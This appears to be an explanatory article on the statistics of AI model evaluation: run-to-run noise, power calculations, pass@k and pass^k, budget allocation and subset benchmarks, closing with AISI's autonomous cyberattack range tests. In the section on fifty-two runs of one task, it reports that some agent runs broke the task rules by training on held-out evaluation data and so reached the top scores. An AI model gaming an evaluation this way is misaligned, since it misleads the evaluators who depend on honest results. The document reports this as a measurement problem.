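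The data from Bjarnason and colleagues don't show that such divergence makes scores noisier as tasks get longer, though they expect it to and may be right. The variance of a pass-or-fail attempt depends only on its success rate, however early two attempts diverge. Wang's rule of thumb assumes that about half of a model's total variance lies within questions. For 500 tasks, this predicts a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/1000) between full runs, where p is the agent's average score. Over the twelve combinations, the predicted value averages 1.4 points and the measured value 1.3, so long agent runs seem to be about as noisy as Wang's model predicts.

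The differences among the twelve standard deviations may be due to chance. An estimate from ten full runs is typically off by about 24%, and the twelve values scatter around their average by about that much. Comparing results task by task gives a much more precise estimate. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with a 50% success rate and five answers each, estimating the run-to-run variance from the five total scores gave an error variance about 500 times that of the estimate from question-level results. On SWE-bench Verified, two full runs are enough for a good estimate. Half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree is an estimate of the within-question variance. Dividing it by the number of tasks, 500, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation to within about 4%.

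### From the spread to a number of full runs

Call the standard deviation between full runs s. The average of K full runs has variance s²/K, and the difference between two agents' averages has variance 2s²/K. A true gap of δ has to equal 2.80 standard errors for 80% power at 5% significance, as before, so

K = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² × s² / δ²

With s = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, the required number of full runs per agent is 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. Comparing two agents therefore takes 9,000 task attempts for a 2-point gap and 36,000 for a 1-point gap, and the larger figure is more than half the number of attempts Bjarnason and colleagues collected.

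The formula assumes that s is known. An evaluator who estimates s only from the total scores being compared needs about one more full run per agent. Stricter significance levels also require more runs. At the 1% level, detecting the 2-point gap takes 14 full runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate that 8 full runs would detect a 1-point gap at the lowest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points. Planning on 8 runs would be unwise, because the 0.7 came from Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, which solved 16.4% of tasks. At that score, Wang's rule predicts a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would require 22 runs. For much stronger agents that score 90%, the rule predicts 0.95 points, so 4 full runs per agent would detect a 2-point gap and 15 would detect a 1-point gap.

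### What unlimited runs would still miss

This calculation applies only to the fixed-benchmark target. It omits ω² from the paired formula and solves for the number of answers instead of the number of questions. For the population target, a variance of ω²/500 remains no matter how many runs there are, so the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is 2.80 × √(ω²/500).

Bjarnason and colleagues do not report ω², so the table assumes three values. All three cases use s = 1.5 points, which corresponds to a within-question variance of 0.1125 for each agent, or 0.225 for the difference between two single attempts.

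- The lowest value, 0.006, is 0.225/36 and matches Wang's two related training runs on this benchmark, whose between-question standard error was a sixth of the within-question one.
- The middle value, 0.056, assumes that it is half, which was near the upper end for different models on MATH500.
- The highest, 0.1125, assumes that half of each agent's variance lies between tasks and that the agents' true success rates have a correlation of only 0.5.

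| Full runs per agent | These 500 tasks only | ω² = 0.006 | ω² = 0.056 | ω² = 0.1125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.0 points | 6.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 36 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0 points | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |

The omission does little harm when comparing two versions of one agent with nine full runs, but it matters a great deal for agents built on different models. Going from 9 to 36 full runs lowers the detectable difference only from 3.6 to 3.1 points in the middle case, and detecting a 2-point difference would take at least 1,100 tasks. The last column is probably pessimistic for agents with similar scores. It implies a total variance of 0.34 with one attempt per task, but Wang found that comparisons on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard follow his rule, which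 gives about 0.23 at these scores.

Some effects are so large that the choice of target does not matter. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero, using the same scaffold. That 11-point drop is far larger than any entry in the table. SWE-bench Verified also has known faulty tests, and more runs do not correct the errors they cause.

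### Error bars that show only reruns

The same omission affects the error bars around a single agent's score. An evaluator can run a benchmark several times and publish the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the square root of the number of runs, as the standard error. Wang objects to this practice, using the example of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of hard command-line tasks for agents. He calls its confidence intervals incorrect because they leave out the noise from the choice of questions.

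Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100 tasks, so a standard error based only on reruns could leave out a lot of uncertainty from the sampling of tasks. For example, if an agent solves half the tasks on average over five full runs of a 100-task benchmark, and half of the variance lies between tasks, the standard error from reruns alone is 1.6 percentage points. Including the sampling of tasks raises it to 3.9 points.

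One good reason to use such error bars anyway is that performance on the fixed tasks can be what matters. A developer who changes a scaffold may want to know whether its score on the usual 500 tasks has changed, and a researcher who tries to reproduce a published score needs to know how much it varies by chance. An error bar from reruns is correct for both purposes, provided it is labeled with the variation it covers.

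The other reason, which Wang accepts, is that rerun noise sometimes accounts for most of the variance. In his comparison of related training runs, with one attempt per task, leaving out the between-question variance makes the standard error of the difference only about 1% too small. This reason weakens as the evaluator averages more runs. With nine full runs per model, the true standard error is 12% larger than the estimate from rerun noise alone, and with 36 it is 41% larger.

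### At least one success, or nothing but successes

An agent with an average score of 34% might solve the same third of the tasks on every run, or it might solve each task on about a third of its runs. Researchers distinguish these cases with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For a task with true success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Averaging either measure over tasks gives its benchmark score, which equals the ordinary average score when k = 1.

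DeepSWE-preview had an average score of 34.4% with the R2E-Gym scaffold. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@5 as an optimistic bound and pass^5 as a pessimistic one. Pass@5 is useful in practice only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked.

To estimate them, suppose that an agent attempts a task K times and succeeds c times. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. The unbiased estimators are

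pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, and the pass^k estimate is the share that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the pass^5 estimate is 22%.

Putting the observed rate c/K straight into p^k, which here would give 0.8⁵, or 33%, overestimates pass^k on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this happens because p^k curves upwards, so overestimates of p raise the result more than underestimates lower it. With ten attempts at a task whose true rate is 50%, this method gives an average of 6.7% for pass^5, more than twice the true 3.1%. For the same reason, it underestimates pass@k on average.

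Milletarì and Kundu also derive the exact sampling variance of the unbiased estimators. For pass^k on one task it is

variance = Σ w_r × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

where w_r is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. The overlap matters because the 252 groups all come from the same ten attempts. Replacing p by 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

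The error of an average score is largest on tasks that the agent solves about half the time, while the error of pass^k is largest on tasks that it nearly always solves. With ten attempts at a task whose true solve rate p is 90%, the standard error is 9 points for the average score and 33 points for pass^5. At a true rate of 50%, the standard errors are 16 and 7 points. They differ because a small change in p changes p^k by about k × p^(k − 1) times as much, which for k = 5 is a factor of 3.3 at 90% and 0.3 at 50%. For pass@5, the error is largest on tasks that the agent rarely solves.

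The table applies this to an agent with an average score of 34.4% over 500 tasks and ten full runs. It assumes that the true success rates follow the U-shaped distribution behind Wang's rule. The fit is rough, since the distribution implies a pass@5 of 59% and a pass^5 of 13%, while DeepSWE-preview achieved 52.9% and 15.5%.

| Measure | Standard error, these 500 tasks | Standard error, population of tasks |
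|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Pass@5 | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Pass^5 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |

The standard error of pass^5 is modest in absolute terms, but pass^5 is much lower than the average score. As a fraction of the score, the standard error on the fixed tasks is almost three times as large for pass^5 as for the average score.

Estimating pass^k requires at least k attempts per task, and preferably many more. Five attempts form only one group of five, so each task contributes a single yes or no to pass^5. Doubling to ten attempts cuts the fixed-benchmark standard error of pass^5 by 38% in this example, compared with 29% for the average score. Milletarì and Kundu warn that putting the observed rate into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero for tasks that an agent always solved or never solved, even though ten failures in a row are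 quite possible at a true success rate of 10%.

A study's result can also depend on the measure it uses. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b on about 500 business tasks before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The average score rose by 4 to 15 points in each of the five groups of tasks. The difference was no longer significant for pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable for pass@20. Training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

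### Fifty-two runs of one task

Bjarnason and colleagues spread their attempts over 500 tasks, whereas Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task. An agent tries to improve a working program that predicts which airline flights will leave late. The score is the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The researchers ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times.

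Among runs that obeyed the task's rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. When two agents on the same model were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The paper estimates the number of runs needed as 16s²/δ², which is the formula for full runs with 2 × 7.85 rounded up. For the widest gaps between agents on two of the models, this gives about 39 and 113 runs per agent. The paper notes that these gaps were chosen after seeing the data, which makes the required numbers of runs look smaller than they should.

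Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and the seven highest scores were among them. Including the ten runs raises the median standard deviation to 0.0133, which would increase the required number of runs by about 55%.

Repetition still helped produce a good program. Keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings. This selection is the counterpart of pass@k for a continuous score, and it works here because the best attempt can be identified almost perfectly from the agents' evaluation data.

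However, running the agents more times on one task cannot show how they would rank on another. Even on the same task, the finished programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original when tested on flights from the following year.

### One run of sixty tasks

Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, used the opposite design, with 60 tasks and one attempt per task. He tested methods that make a model try again when its first answer seems doubtful, and compared each with the model's ordinary answers using the exact McNemar test. If every change is an improvement, significance at the 5% level requires at least six changed tasks out of 60, an observed gain of 10 points, because six improvements give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031 and five give 0.0625. If one task changes for the worse, significance requires at least eight improvements, a net gain of almost 12 points.

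Sethi's claim that effects below 10 points are unreachable holds only for the observed gain. His own power figures show that a true gain of 5 points would reach significance 8% of the time, because chance sometimes produces six changes. A true gain of 10 points would reach it only 56% of the time, and 80% power requires a true gain of about 13 points.

Even that assumes no task changes for the worse, which is unrealistic for two different coding agents. With the noise found on SWE-bench Verified and the middle value of ω², a comparison in which each agent attempts 60 tasks once would detect a difference of about 19 points. Unlimited attempts would reduce this to about 9 points for the population target. Evaluations that test agents on a small subset of a benchmark to save money can therefore detect only very large differences.

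Sethi also found that a method that only replaces wrong answers cannot improve more tasks than the model originally got wrong. An evaluator can check this limit before running the comparison. On 60 school math problems, his model made only four mistakes. Correcting all four would have given a p-value of 0.125, so even a perfect method could not have produced a significant result.

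## Dividing a fixed budget between questions and repeated answers

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy more questions or more answers to each question. Each new question costs money to write, check and supply with any files or software it needs. The best split depends on the cost of a question, the cost of an answer, and how much scores vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. The evaluator can estimate both variances from a pilot.

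### A pilot of 1,000 answers

Inspect Evals is an open-source collection of more than 70 evaluations, created by the UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how its maintainers choose K, the number of answers per question. They have a model answer 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each, then calculate the within-question variance and the variance of the 100 question averages. Using a criterion from Miller, they raise K until the within-question variance divided by K is much smaller than the variance of the averages. Beyond that point, more answers per question barely improve the score's precision.

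The evaluator still has to subtract within/10 from the variance of the averages to get the between-question variance. With Miller's evenly spread success rates, the averages have a variance of 0.100 and the between-question variance is 0.083, so the uncorrected variance is 20% too high. Bringing within/K down to a tenth of the between-question variance takes 20 answers per question, but an evaluator using the uncorrected variance would choose 17. The error is larger when the pilot has fewer answers per question, and with two answers the uncorrected variance is twice the true value.

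This criterion shows when more answers stop helping for a given set of questions, but not whether using the budget for more questions would have helped more. Twenty answers to each of 100 questions give a standard error of 3.0 points for the population target, whereas one answer to each of 2,000 questions gives 1.1 points.

### Adding the price of a question

Let c_q be the cost of one question and c_s the cost of one sampled answer. A question with K answers costs c_q + K × c_s, so a budget B pays for B/(c_q + K × c_s) questions. Putting this number into the variance formula gives

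variance of the mean score = (between + within/K) × (c_q + K × c_s) / B

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms. Two of them do not involve K. Of the others, between × c_s × K grows with K and within × c_q / K shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

K = √((c_q/c_s) × (within/between))

Rearranging this shows that, at the best K, the ratio of money spent on answers to money spent on questions equals the ratio of within/K to the between-question variance. The Inspect criterion, which raises K until within/K is a tenth of the between-question variance, is therefore optimal when ten times as much is spent on questions as on answers. That may be true of a small set of expert-written questions, but it is far from true of a large public benchmark that is free to download.

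If questions are free and plentiful, the formula gives K = 0, but K must be at least one, so each answer should go to a new question. Human evaluation shows the same pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of machine translation systems than rating half as many documents twice.

Now suppose that a question costs 12 times as much as an answer and that the within-question variance is three times the between-question variance. The best K is √(12 × 3) = 6. The table shows what a budget of $1,800 buys at $12 per question and $1 per answer, for a model that averages 50%.

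| Answers per question (K) | Questions | Total answers | Standard error, population target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 138 | 4.3 points |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 3.2 points |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 3.1 points |
| 12 | 75 | 900 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 56 | 1,120 | 3.6 points |

In this example, getting the same precision from one answer per question would cost about $3,470, compared with $1,800 for six answers per question. But the choice hardly matters between 3 and 12 answers. In general, using half or twice the best K raises the cost of a given precision by at most 12.5%, so a rough estimate of the variance ratio is good enough.

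Because the optimum is flat, an evaluator can also use far fewer answers per question when the formula gives an impractically large K. If an expert charges $50 to write a question and an answer costs one cent, the same variance ratio gives K = 122. Thirty answers per question would achieve the same precision at about 5% higher total cost.

The price c_s has to cover one answer from every model that will take the test. If 12 similarly priced models answer the questions in the $12 example, one more answer per question from each model costs $12 in total instead of $1, and the best K for each model's own score falls from 6 to about 2.

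For a paired comparison, ω² replaces the between-question variance, and the within-question variance includes both models' answer noise. Since ω² is often small, the best K is often larger than for a single score. In the earlier example, collecting four answers per question reduced the number of questions by 60% but raised the total number of answers by 60%. This saves money only if a question costs more than two answers, one from each model.

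### When there are no more questions to buy

Once the evaluation includes every available question, the rest of the budget goes to more answers per question (K). For the population target, where extra answers eventually stop helping, the Inspect criterion is a sensible way to decide when to stop adding them.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares several ways of spending a budget on 200 MMLU questions. A pilot with 30 questions suggested that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. When each question was asked once with a single prompt, the error stopped falling after all 200 questions had been used. A strategy based on the estimated variances was to add the 170 remaining questions first and then reword the prompts. Rewording can be a better use of the budget than repetition because each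 reworded prompt also produces a new answer, and users phrase the same question differently.

This kind of planning comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies the theory to AI evaluations. A "G-study" estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as questions, prompts or raters. A "D-study" then calculates how precise other designs would be.

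Sometimes the budget covers only part of a second pass. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider a budget of 1,100 answers for 880 tasks from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. They estimate the average over five planned runs of each task and use the number of disagreements in the 220 pairs to bound the estimate's error. On recorded results, the 95% intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 randomly selected runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

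Random selection is a fairly weak baseline, because it would leave about 24% of the tasks without any run. The more important result concerns the width of the confidence interval. With one run per task, the evaluator cannot tell a model that always repeats its results from one whose results vary between runs, so a valid interval for the fixed tasks has to stay wide even if the model is perfectly consistent. Cheng and colleagues prove that for a perfectly consistent model, the width can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of tasks, but that repeating a constant share of the tasks lets it shrink as one over the number of tasks. An interval for the wider population of questions does not need these repeats, because the spread of single answers across questions already includes both the variance between questions and the variance between repeated answers to the same question.

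### When one model costs more per answer

In a comparison, the more expensive model should usually answer each question fewer times. Suppose that an answer costs c_A from model A and c_B from model B. The answer noise in the difference is σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B. One more answer from A reduces it by roughly σ_A²/K_A² and costs c_A, so a dollar spent on A reduces the noise by σ_A²/(K_A² × c_A). At the best split, a dollar spent on B achieves the same reduction, since otherwise moving money from one model to the other would help. Setting the two expressions equal and taking square roots gives

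K_A : K_B = σ_A/√c_A : σ_B/√c_B

If two models are equally noisy but one costs nine times as much per answer, the cheaper one should answer three times as often. At 90 cents and 10 cents per answer, $6 per question buys 5 answers from the expensive model and 15 from the cheap one, which leaves a combined noise of σ² × (1/5 + 1/15), or 0.27σ². Taking six answers from each model, or spending $3 on each, also uses the $6 but leaves 0.33σ².

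The same rule extends to answers that take several steps. In *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), an agent searches for evidence, then a model reads it and answers the question. The evaluator can repeat the whole search or only the reading. The best number of readings per search is (σ_r/√c_r) / (σ_t/√c_t), where σ_r² and c_r are the variance and cost of a reading and σ_t² and c_t are those of a search. Repeating the reading is more worthwhile when readings cost little and vary a lot compared with searches.

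One of the paper's designs has 446 questions with two searches each, and another has 298 questions with three searches each. Both have one reading per search, so they use almost the same number of searches and readings, 892 and 894 of each. If the questions are free, the variance formula favours the design with 446 questions for almost any values of the variances.

In practice the variances are unknown at the start. For several judges with different prices, *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the variances and adapts the split during the evaluation.

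### Simulating the evaluation from a pilot

The formulas work best for averages and large samples. For a small evaluation, an unusual metric or a complicated test, the evaluator can estimate power by simulation:

1. Estimate from the pilot how the models' success rates vary across questions and how strongly the two models' rates correlate.
2. Set the average difference between the models to the smallest one that matters, δ.
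3. Generate success rates for n questions, then K answers per model to each question.
4. Apply the exact test planned for the real data, including any correction for multiple comparisons.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.

The evaluator then varies n and K and picks the cheapest combination that reaches 80% power. The evaluator can check the test by repeating the simulation with δ = 0, where about 5% of the results should be significant. A higher share means the test is invalid for this design.

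Such a simulation is misleading if it treats the pilot's observed success rates as the true rates. With two answers per question, every observed rate is 0%, 50% or 100%. If the true rates are evenly spread between 0% and 100%, the simulated within-question variance is half what it should be and the between-question variance is double. The ratio of within-question to between-question variance is then 0.5 instead of 2, which makes repeated answers look much less useful than they are. With one answer per question, every observed rate is 0% or 100%, so the simulated model would give the same result on a question every time. Fitting a smooth distribution of true rates to the corrected variances, and drawing the simulated rates from it, fixes this.

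The pilot also has to be large enough. For evenly spread rates, the 1,000 answers in the Inspect pilot give a standard error of about 6% for the within-question variance and about 12% for the between-question variance. K is then typically within 10% of its correct value. With only 20 questions and two answers each, the estimated between-question variance would be zero or negative in about 6% of pilots, and the formula for K would not give a usable value.

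Errors in the number of questions are more serious than errors in K. If the pilot underestimates V by 20%, the plan will include 20% too few questions, and power will be 71% instead of 80%. Evaluators can reduce this risk by planning with a value near the upper end of the pilot's confidence interval for V.

Taking δ from the pilot is worst of all. Suppose that two models truly differ by 3 points and that both answer the same 100 pilot questions once. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so one pilot in six shows a gap of at least 8 points. An evaluation planned to detect an 8-point gap would use 307 questions and have only 18% power to detect the true 3-point difference. Evaluators who proceed only after a promising pilot are especially likely to make this mistake, because they select the pilots that overestimated the gap.

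A pilot can also guide how many answers each question receives. *Position* (2025) proposes Neyman allocation, a method from survey sampling that gives each question a number of answers proportional to the standard deviation of the model's results on it. The evaluator estimates these standard deviations from a few initial answers to every question, then allocates the remaining budget mainly to questions with mixed results.

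The potential gain is modest. For the fixed-benchmark target, Neyman allocation with known standard deviations reduces the variance by about 7% if success rates are evenly spread, and by 19% if they follow the U-shaped distribution behind Wang's rule with an average success rate of 50%.

Using a small pilot to decide how many more answers each question gets can also bias the score. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of getting a question right and the pilot samples two answers. If both are correct, which happens 64% of the time, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the question gets no more answers and keeps a score of 100%. If both are wrong, it stays at 0% for the same reason. If the two disagree, the question gets many more answers, which bring its score close to 80%. On average the question scores about 90%. Hard questions score too low on average, but the two biases do not cancel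 on a benchmark where the model gets most questions right. Giving every question the same number of answers seems preferable unless the pilot is large.

### How many ratings per item?

Human ratings raise the same problem, because people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, much as a model's answers to the same question vary. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, used simulations to study how to split a budget between N items and K ratings per item.

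Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, use a simulator that generates ratings from a pool of people and responses from two models, one of which has a chosen amount of added error. It draws K responses per item from each source, scores both models against the human ratings, and calculates a p-value for the difference. They report that the budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500.

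The researchers fitted the simulator to five sets of real ratings. Toxicity contains social media comments, DICES contains chatbot conversations rated for safety, and D3code contains ratings of offensiveness from 21 countries. The other two, JobsQ1 and JobsQ3, come from different questions about the same job-related tweets. For one level of added error, the table gives the smallest tested budget that reached p ≤ 0.05 and the best K at that budget. The number of items is the budget divided by K.

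| Ratings | Accuracy: budget and best K | Items | Total variation: budget and best K | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500, K = 1 | 2,500 | 1,000, K = 120 | about 8 |
| DICES | 1,000, K = 1 | 1,000 | 500, K = 80 | about 6 |
| D3code | 2,500, K = 2 | 1,250 | 1,000, K = 140 | about 7 |
| JobsQ1 | 250, K = 1 | 250 | 250, K = 40 | about 6 |
| JobsQ3 | 500, K = 100 | 5 | 250, K = 240 | about 1 |

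Accuracy here measures how often the model's most common response to an item matches the most common human rating. One rating per item is usually enough, because errors on individual items average out over many items. JobsQ3 is the exception because its ratings fall into 12 categories, so a few ratings may not show which category is most common.

Total variation instead measures how far the model's whole distribution of responses to an item is from the human distribution. A single rating per item gives almost no information about whether people split 60–40 or 90–10 on it, and adding more items doesn't help. The best K therefore depends on the metric. Similarly, estimating pass^5 requires at least five attempts at each task.

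Taking more ratings per item can hide a difference in accuracy. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of trials with one rating per item, but in only 23% with 250 ratings on each of ten items. With 250 ratings per item, the worse model's most common response is usually also right, and with only ten items, the two models probably tie often.

Korn and Welty conclude that about 1,000 ratings can give highly reproducible results if the split suits the metric, and that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item. On every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings, but accuracy needed 2,500 on two of the five datasets. Their criterion is also a p-value of 0.05. Requiring 80% power instead would take about twice as many ratings if a design typically gives that p-value.

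The small number of items in the table is a better reason for caution, because six or seven conversations cannot represent the range of things people say to chatbots, whatever the p-value. So few items probably look sufficient in the simulator because its added error affects different items in similar ways, while real models tend to differ in which items they handle well. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of error or validate the plans on newly collected ratings. Their study supports collecting many ratings per item for metrics like total variation, but not using only a handful of items.

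*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests that the budgets were too optimistic for another reason. One person usually rates many items, so their habits affect all of those ratings. Accounting for this increased the required budgets and raised the best K for DICES under one metric from 40 to 100.

### Can 100 questions replace 14,000?

If each question costs money to run, an evaluator may prefer a small subset of questions that predicts the score on the whole benchmark. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reported in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 carefully chosen questions are enough to accurately estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions. Such methods use earlier models' results to find questions that represent many others.

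For a random subset of n questions from a benchmark of N, the variance around the model's true score on the full benchmark is

(1 − n/N) × between/n + within/(nK)

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for comparisons of judges. Choosing questions well can reduce only the first term, because 100 answers are noisy even if the questions represent the benchmark perfectly. With Miller's evenly spread success rates and one answer to each of 100 questions, this noise alone means that the smallest difference between two models detectable at 80% power is about 16 points.

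Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how often small subsets of a benchmark rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used published results for hundreds of models and called a subset reliable at a given score gap if it correctly ranked at least 80% of the model pairs with that gap. With ten questions, no method of selecting questions was reliable for gaps below 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro or 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard. With about 250 questions, most methods were reliable at 2 points, and random selection did about as well as the others.

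Careful selection therefore helps mainly when the subset is tiny. With ten questions from MMLU, tinyBenchmarks ranked two models reliably if their scores differed by at least 12.5 points, and random selection did so if they differed by at least 20. Neither method would separate most competing models. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, which is too close for any of the methods to rank reliably with 25 questions.

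Even this test is more lenient than a power analysis. Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors, but detecting the gap at 5% significance with 80% power requires 2.80. A random subset that correctly ranks models 2 points apart 80% of the time therefore has 80% power only for gaps of about 6.7 points or more.

Another approach is to predict the missing results. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. A random sample combined with a regression on earlier models' results outperformed most of the more elaborate methods. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) extends the idea and tests it on subsets of 5% to 15% of a benchmark.

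All the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested rely on the new model resembling earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* reports that they became much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them, and that few then beat a simple average. This is a serious limitation because people often most want to evaluate a new model that may be the strongest yet. A random subset is less precise than these methods are at their best, but its standard error remains valid even for a model unlike earlier ones.

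For agents, the share of tasks needed varies widely between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed evaluations to find how many tasks would have been enough to reach the same conclusion about which of two agents scored higher. A subset counted as sufficient if wrong conclusions stayed within 5%, no more than 25% of comparisons were undecided, and the tasks covered the benchmark's main groups. AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and the tool-use benchmark tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and the smaller SWE-bench Lite did not meet the criteria even at 95%.

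The variance formula helps explain why SWE-bench Verified needs so many tasks. Assuming the total variance of 0.23 from Wang's rule, results on 250 of its 500 tasks estimate the gap between two agents' final scores with a standard error of about 2.1 points. With 450 tasks, the standard error is still 0.7 points, which is too large to settle the order of agents that finish within a point of each other. On SWE-bench Lite, smaller subsets are enough when a lead of 5 or 10 points is required.

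Huang treats the completed record as correct, but that record usually contains only one attempt per task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified typically varies by about 1.5 points between full runs. When two agents score within a point of each other, running the last 10% of the tasks mostly reproduces that run's chance ordering, which could easily change if both agents were run again.

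## Ten runs of a long cyberattack test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks without human help. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model can use up to 100 million tokens in each run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and was the first model to complete it. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 runs for a newer checkpoint of the same model and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

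Such runs are slow and expensive. AISI later built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on that network, and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

All ten runs of "The Last Ones" use the same task, so n is 1 and K is 10. The spread between runs measures only within-question variance, not how the model would do on another network. AISI had only two such networks in May, so it left them out of its estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing.

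The completion rate also depends on the token limit, since a failed run may simply have run out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that higher token limits substantially raised scores on several benchmarks, including AISI's cyber tests. Ten times as many runs with a tenth of the tokens each would use about the same number of tokens in total and give a more precise estimate of the completion rate, but the rate itself would be much lower.

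### What 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10 establish

One success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack. Ten straight failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because a model that completes the attack in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of failing all ten.

Estimating the completion rate is harder. The exact 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains every true rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 3 completions out of 10, the lower end is the rate at which 3 or more completions would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. This interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. For 6 out of 10, it runs from 26.2% to 87.8%.

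Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so a comparison needs its own test. Fisher's exact test takes the total of nine completions in the 20 runs as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as six to three. If both checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of the nine completions 18.5% of the time. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.37. With three completions for one checkpoint, the other would have needed nine out of 10 for a significant difference.

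The test would probably have missed a real improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs each would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. The sample-size formula for separate groups shows what 80% power requires:

n = 7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.3² = 39.3

Here n counts runs per model, so each model needs about 40 runs. Fisher's test is stricter than the test the formula assumes and needs about 48. At the median prices for Zero Energy, 40 runs of each Astra model would cost roughly $24,000, if average costs are close to the medians. A government that wants to know how fast attack capability is growing may be able to afford that, but 40 runs at 42.6 hours each would also need many machines at once.

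AISI says the newer checkpoint "delivered stronger cyber results", and it has evidence besides these ten runs. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one could not complete it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, the difference on this network has a p-value of 0.21, and an exact test combining both networks gives about 0.07. The improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

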